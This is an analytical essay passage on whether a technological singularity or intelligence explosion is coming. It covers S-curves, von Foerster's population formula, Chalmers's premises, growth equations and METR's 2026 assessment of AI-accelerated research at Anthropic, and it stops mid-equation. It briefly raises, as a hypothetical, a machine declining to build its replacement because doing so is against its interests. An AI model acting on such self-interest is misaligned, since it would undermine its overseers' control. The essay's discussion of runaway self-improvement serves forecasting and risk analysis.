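The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that no natural growth process stays exponential. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that apparently exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near a ceiling. In a logistic curve, the standard version, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises toward its ceiling. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, so data from that stage can hardly show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

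Kurzweil had already responded to this kind of objection in his 2001 essay. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes, as the fifth method of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argued that when one method slowed down, another took over, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth.

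A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under certain conditions. The overall trend is exponential if, for example, each new method has a ceiling a thousand times higher than the last and arrives twenty years later, but growth falls below exponential if the methods arrive further and further apart. Four successful replacements in computing are some evidence that the next will come, but other technologies ran out of replacements. Airliner speeds rose rapidly until the 1960s, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed as those of that decade. Chipmakers now stack memory and some other circuits in layers, but their processors are still made of silicon transistors, so it is unclear whether Kurzweil's sixth method has arrived.

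In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011) argued that faster computers would not be enough without intelligent software, and that writing such software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They believed that progress towards this understanding slows as it advances, because the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to describe it. They called this the "complexity brake".

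Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's complexity is limited because its design comes from the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Most of the brain's trillions of connections must therefore come from repeated patterns and from learning. The genome's small size shows that the starting design is compact, but not that people can easily work out how it becomes a brain, because a short program can have very complicated results.

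Events since 2011 have supported Kurzweil's conclusion more than his argument. Engineers trained large networks on large amounts of data to write, translate and program, without the theory of thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. A complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI as much as they expected. The brake matters more for the merger, since a device that adds new levels to a person's neocortex has to work with the brain as it is.

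### A singularity fitted to world population

The law is an extrapolation, and scientists had earlier extrapolated a different trend to a singularity and given a date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in *Science*. Their paper, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), argued that people differ from other animals because they communicate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. People form coalitions against nature, and a larger population may be better at producing food and avoiding danger. If so, the growth rate rises with the size of the population, and the population follows a hyperbola.

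They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this curve:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The curve deviated from the estimates by about 7% on average and reached infinity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues chose Friday the 13th of that month for their title. They also calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

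The exact day was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not believe that the population would become infinite. The curve also gave absurd results when extended backwards. It placed the first human about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time thought the universe was at most 24 billion years old.

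For the next three decades, though, the formula was very successful. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes the economist Javier Birchenall's essay on the paper. Birchenall found that the formula did better than the projections of demographers, who repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The table compares the formula with mid-year United Nations estimates.

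| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a figure of 8.30 billion people for 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year. The formula gives nearly sixty times as many for the same date.

A hyperbola needs a growth rate that keeps rising, but the population's growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper came out, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The population was then above the curve and growing faster than the curve required, so it didn't fall below the curve until about 1993. Writers therefore date the break anywhere from the 1960s to the 1990s.

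The formula failed because fertility fell, not because food or space ran out. Fertility fell as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, and families moved to cities. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports a fall from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in the United Nations' 2024 revision, which projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended halving the birth rate, to an average family of slightly more than two children, and thought this would need a deliberate system of control. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes, and most of the fall came from decisions families made for themselves.

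Demographers objected from the beginning that a population can't double in less time than the nine months it takes a baby to develop, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. By the formula, the doubling time would have fallen below nine months in the spring of 2025. The objection was correct, but it ruled out only the last year and a half of the curve, so nobody could have used it to predict that the trend would break in the 1960s.

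The date was also less certain than the formula suggested. *End of the world in 2026* shows that a curve with a singularity around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits the population figures reasonably well. Birchenall argues that the prediction failed because von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

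### Singularities in lists of milestones

Kurzweil's longest trend, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, has a different weakness, because someone has to choose which events to include. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis combined thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe into one series. Kurzweil used this material in the 2005 book, plotting milestones from fifteen lists to show that the acceleration did not come from his own choice of events.

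Fifteen lists are better than one, but their compilers shared a bias. They all lived at about the same time and knew recent history in more detail than ancient history. Someone who lists the personal computer and the Web separately, though they are only 14 years apart on Kurzweil's chart, may not separate two changes in stone tools that were 100,000 years apart.

The shape of the chart is also a problem for the law. Kurzweil plotted the age of each milestone against the time to the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. The gap between milestones is therefore roughly proportional to how long ago they occurred. This pattern is hyperbolic, whereas his law leads to an exponential or a double exponential.

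The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev (2018) worked out the curve in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications*. For the series of milestones from Kurzweil's book, he found that their frequency, in milestones per year, closely follows a simple formula, with *t* again standing for the year:

*y* ≈ 2 / (2029 − *t*)

A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev noted that both curves closely resemble von Foerster's equation, and he took the resemblance to reflect a real regularity in how complexity has grown over billions of years.

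The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. On Korotayev's curve, about 1.4 milestones occur each time the interval remaining before 2029 halves. A compiler who remembered fewer events the further back they were would produce the same pattern, with the singularity near the date of the list. Someone doing this in 1800 would have found a singularity close to 1800. The lists date from around 2000 and the singularities come a little more than 25 years later, but only the last few entries determine that difference. Moving the singularity from 2000 to 2029 changes the time between it and an event 10,000 years ago by only about 0.3%.

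The agreement with von Foerster's date does not add much support either, since the population stopped following that curve decades ago. Even people who accept the milestones disagree about what they imply. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his series, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would fall. Korotayev interprets the date in the late 2020s as a turning point after which development gradually slows, and sees no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts. A fitted curve can show that change sped up over a long period, but to predict what happens next, we need to know what drove the growth and whether it is still doing so.

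In von Foerster's case, growth came from a feedback loop in which more people developed more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped having more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI might restore it, because money could pay for machines that do research without the population having to grow.

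## Under what conditions would self-improving AI run away?

In Alexander's suggestion, people still design the machines. I. J. Good had already considered what would happen if machines did that too. He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; other writers usually date it to 1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

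### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Good made the second claim on the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit this condition, but a book passage on Bookmate includes it.

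"Unquestionably" is too strong. If people built the first machine and it designs machines better than they do, it can probably build something better than itself. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvement will be large, or that the next machine will produce an equally large one.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that readers could see which step they were accepting:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
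2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each "soon." He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster.

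Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain more accurately would not make the emulation more intelligent either. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies now use machine learning to build the leading AI systems, so this premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

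The third premise contains Good's reasoning, and it depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, a case Chalmers also considered, the machines keep improving forever and never get more than about 21% above where they started.

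Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but he still found the thesis plausible because small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to design the computer, and an average person would have designed nothing comparable. This example shows that returns can be steep within the human range, on a problem that was ready to be solved, but it gives little evidence about machines beyond that range. When Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

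In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad later argued that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom had overcome the case for scepticism. He was criticising a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the growth of artificial agents' general intelligence accelerates enough to cause a discontinuity in human history. Someone could accept Chalmers's slower timetable and still agree with much of this criticism.

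Chalmers qualified all three premises with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motivation. People might ban the work, or a machine might decide that building its own replacement was against its interests. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely obstacle, although cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him they did not expect the American government to prevent such research, because a foreign power would then get there first. Even with this qualification, the third premise would be false if intelligence turned out to have diminishing returns.

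### The growth equation

The proportionality thesis concerns generations, and does not determine how long a generation takes. To get a speed, we can use the same kind of equation that Sandberg reviewed for knowledge, with intelligence *I* in its place:

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

The constant *k* sets the initial speed, and *p* measures how strongly the current level of intelligence affects the rate of improvement. Doubling *I* multiplies this rate by 2^*p*. At *p* = 1 the rate also doubles, so intelligence grows exponentially. At *p* = 0.5 the rate rises by only 41%, and at *p* = 1.5 by 183%.

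If *I* starts at 1, the solution for any *p* other than 1 is:

*I* = [1 − (*p* − 1)*kt*]^(−1/(*p* − 1))

When *p* is above 1, the bracket reaches zero after 1/[(*p* − 1)*k*] years, and *I* becomes infinite. The table uses *k* = 0.5 per year.

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
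| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The value of *p* depends on how we measure intelligence. If we squared every score, the exponents 0.5 and 1.5 would become 0.75 and 1.25, although the machines would be the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a real example from chess, where programs have improved at a roughly steady pace on the Elo rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential if we measure it by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the choice of scale.

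The infinity is more robust, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Taking logarithms of the right-hand column would still give an infinity at year 4. But a measure can become infinite without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its reliability has only reached 100%.

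### Does self-improvement settle at a fixed point?

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who favours an intelligence distributed across people and networks, objects that a process applied to its own output usually settles down. For example, taking the square root of 100 repeatedly gives 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and the results approach 1. Mathematicians call 1 a fixed point because taking its square root leaves it unchanged.

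His other example is a program that makes programs run faster. Applied to itself, it might double its own speed. The improved version would find less left to improve and might gain a factor of 1.3, and the next 1.1. The program would then be about 2.9 times as fast as the original, with little improvement left to make. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, behave similarly. An optimising compiler can produce a faster version of itself by compiling its own source code. But if the faster version compiles that source code again, the result is normally the same program, because running faster does not give it any new ways to optimise code.

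Self-application can settle down, as the square roots show, but repeated squaring takes 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Squaring also has a fixed point at 1, but nearby numbers move away from it. Starting at 1.1, the sequence passes 400 after six steps, while starting at 0.9 it falls towards zero. So the same rule can run away or die out depending on where it starts. Chalmers allowed for this possibility when he asked whether human intelligence is high enough for takeoff.

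Heylighen's program also has a fixed task, runs on a fixed machine and learns nothing from outside, so it is bound to run out of improvements. An AI company uses the money from selling its models to buy more chips, and its researchers can discover unexpected methods through experiments. His objection is a good one against the idea that a mind could become superintelligent by thinking about its own code, but it is weaker against a company or economy whose machines keep getting new hardware and information.

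### What a doubling of effort buys

Since 2025, most of the dispute has been about software. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, but better hardware needs factories that take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on software partly for this reason, and says preliminary evidence suggests that software advances alone could cause an explosion. It uses the term to mean progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which is a much lower standard than growth to infinity.

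Economists model the process by separating two effects. One is that twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work. The other is that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Ord shows how these fit into the growth equation when AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If *A* is the efficiency of the software, doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then:

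d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how well research scales with the number of researchers (1 if there is no duplication), and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent 1 + λ − β is what we called *p*, so growth runs away if λ exceeds β. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion because it yields more AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound because the machines could also try to improve their own intelligence.

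We can apply the condition to Moore's law, where figures from Bloom and colleagues put β at only about a fifth of λ. If the researchers had themselves been programs running on those chips, the loop would easily have met the condition. But the figures cover only research and leave out the cost of the factories and the years spent building them.

For software, the ratio of λ to β is harder to estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the return to research and measures it as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency rises as the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The paper uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year and assumes that effort has tripled every year too. This gives a return of 1, the border between a loop that accelerates and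 one that fades.

They then allow the machines to become more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and ask whether progress would speed up even with no more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires a product of three numbers to exceed 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15%.

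Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% a point. They base this on a report from engineers at the AI company Anthropic that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The newer model in the comparison scored 16 points more than one from early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain was twofold, the effect is only about 4% a point. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is not under way, although the loop appears to be getting stronger.

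That conclusion is reasonable, but the margin is thin. One of the estimates they list has efficiency rising tenfold a year across the whole of training. Changing only that figure raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below their estimate of 9%. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than people assumed, each unit of it produces less progress than they thought.

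Better data would narrow the range, but Ord points out that a measurement over a limited period can't prove or rule out runaway growth unless we already know the form of the equation. Returns above 1 this year may fall later, and weak returns may improve.

### Experiments, chips and data

These calculations treat research effort as one quantity, but researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think. Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as much AI labour but no more chips. If every idea needs its own experiment, research does not speed up. If labour and experiments contribute equally and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula that economists often use, effort rises tenfold. If better planning could replace experiments completely, effort would rise about fiftyfold.

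Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, so experiments matter. They also report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's contributors, tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, but the results were inconclusive. A laboratory could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips, but this would be expensive.

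The chips used for training may be a separate limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which *C* is capability, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used in training:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 10, capability rises with *A* until *A* reaches 10, then stays at 100 however good the algorithms become. An automated laboratory could invent much better methods but have to wait years for enough chips to use them. But the methods researchers have found may suit large runs only because the researchers were doing large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other methods.

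AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost none. The total falls by about half and then stops falling, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. The code that runs calculations on chips has a similar limit. If it already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains like these to produce "growth spurts", which would look like the start of a runaway until the easy improvements ran out.

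A runaway in AI research might not spread to other fields. Chalmers noticed that machines' ability to improve machines could explode without a similar gain in science or diplomacy, unless these abilities were connected. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A laboratory could then make its training code vastly more efficient while its models remained mediocre at running a hospital. But they also say a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which would carry the gains into other fields.

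Money could ease several of these limits, since better models earn more revenue, which can buy chips and data. This loop can speed up progress even if AI never designs a better algorithm, but it is slower and can't grow faster than the economy for long. Chalmers's defeaters also apply to it. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

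### When one step stays slow

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps with the next. In practice, a company has to finish a better system before using it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

With *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting value of 1, *I* becomes infinite after one year in the continuous equation. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, *I* goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million in the years that follow. It remains finite at every date, as it would with any finite gain per step. *I* can reach infinity by a given date only if the loop runs infinitely many times before then, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

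The time each doubling takes also has to shrink quickly enough. It does in Chalmers's speed explosion, where the doublings take two years, one year and six months, but only if every part of the work speeds up. Suppose the first two years consist of 18 months of thinking, which machines can do twice as fast after each doubling, and six months of work that stays at human speed, such as getting approval or waiting for a factory.

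| Doubling | Everything speeds up (months) | Six months stay fixed (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 15 |
| 3rd | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4th | 3 | 8.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 7.1 |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, while in the second, not quite three do. The fixed step in the second case is only a quarter of the work at the start, but it eventually takes up almost all of the doubling time. The doubling time therefore approaches six months, so growth becomes exponential, and the machines need about eight years to improve a thousandfold.

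Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. Generation times now range from seconds for a change to the software around a model, to months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of making chips. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while machines replaced people in one step after another, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off near some ceiling. Chip design or the available training data might set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

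None of this makes the process slow enough to manage. Even if automated research ran at a constant ten times the speed of human research, it would produce a decade of progress every year.

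## Have Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions come true?

Neither man's deadline has passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

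Vinge was right that no superhuman intelligence would appear before 2005. His abstract made a looser claim, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Those thirty years ended in March 2023, but nobody can yet say whether he was right, because we don't know whether the methods of 2023 are enough to create it.

He also described signs to look for. He expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming, but they did not. If one was coming, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas to become commonplace faster. He thought ideas that once took decades to spread were taking about eighteen months, but admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. These signs are weak evidence, because ordinary technical progress would produce them too.

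### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions scored

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions that people can now check. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, which he thought fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

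Kurzweil interpreted his own wording generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct because he treated music players and cameras as portable computers. His evidence that clothing commonly contained computers included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, so even the total depends on how the text is divided.

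Outside assessors were much harsher. The table combines "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false". The 2009 results from volunteers are in *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the 2019 results are in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

| Predictions for | Who scored them | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
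| 2009 | Nine assessors | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers judged only whether a statement was accurate, not whether it was difficult to predict, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true. A forecast of a pandemic "around 2018" could count as true or weakly true, but one that named 2018 exactly could not. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue.

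Five of Kurzweil's 105 statements for 2019 were false according to every volunteer who judged them. These five concerned convincing virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, or artificial touch. Kurzweil did worst on devices that have to work closely with the human body, and the merger of people and AI that he predicts depends on such devices.

Kurzweil's misses might follow a pattern, but neither of two simple corrections seems to suit all of his predictions. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI for 2029. If his dates are usually ten years too early, it would arrive around 2039. If events usually take twice as long as he expects, it would arrive in 2059. Both corrections move his dates later, but AI that writes and converses fluently arrived well before 2029.

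In 2002 Kurzweil also bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with $20,000 at stake, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a hidden machine must converse with judges who are also talking to hidden people and trying to tell which is which. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but says his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". He has a point against critics who expected it to take centuries, but allowing himself four more years after the deadline means he doesn't really predict a specific date.

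### Has AI research started to speed up?

If a runaway had begun, AI companies would be improving their models faster and faster because of AI. The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November.

Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to an estimate reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is based on scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

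METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's old rate of model improvement was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the 80% figure is very uncertain, and that people at Anthropic mainly use the models as assistants. So far, then, the speed-up looks more like Vinge's intelligence amplification than Good's machines designing machines.

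The doubling is also uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real gain, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

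Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In a risk report published in August, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up. METR's later figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

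Anthropic uses the factor of 2 as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's other figures describe how much work the models do. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models did the rating. Employees also estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the overall speed-up could be only twofold, because employees might be 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest.

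A single doubling of the rate does not establish a runaway. Anthropic may have moved to a faster but steady exponential, or the rate may keep rising. We need to see how long the next doubling of the rate takes to tell which. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. METR's result doesn't contradict this, because it rules out only that training compute grew faster than before, and compute could still have grown.

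The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. According to the magazine *Exame*, another paper from September, by more than 20 researchers, said that under some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

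### How long can AI systems work alone?

METR also measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, though the model itself may need much less time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos in spring 2026.

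METR warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests contained too few long tasks. It added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the new tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential rather than a runaway, however short the doubling time is.

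The models did much worse where success was hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both kinds of judgement matter for research, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is good.

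OpenAI has published figures from everyday work, also self-reported. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mostly to people, although one said that an agent had suggested important ideas.

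By these figures, the agents fail more often than not at tasks that take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's tests suggest a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this kind of gap that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is probably right, because real tasks are messier than test tasks, but the rate of improvement is less clear. He finds that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. At lower reliability it grew faster. In October the agents did better at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks half as long, so that horizon at least doubled in seven months. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

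OpenAI's version of the capability index shows its models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is not double the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the field since late 2024. If a runaway has begun at Anthropic, there is no sign of one at OpenAI, its main competitor.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, at which an economy doubles in less than four years. He then asked what the statistics should show if one were approaching.

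His model depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, mainly labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If it is above 1, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computers as these get cheaper, until output depends almost entirely on *AK*, where *K* is the stock of information capital and *A* is its productivity. Suppose that *A* grows at a constant rate *h* and people invest a constant share *s* of output *Y*. Ignoring depreciation, capital then grows at this rate:

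*K*′/*K* = *sY*/*K* ∝ e^(*ht*)

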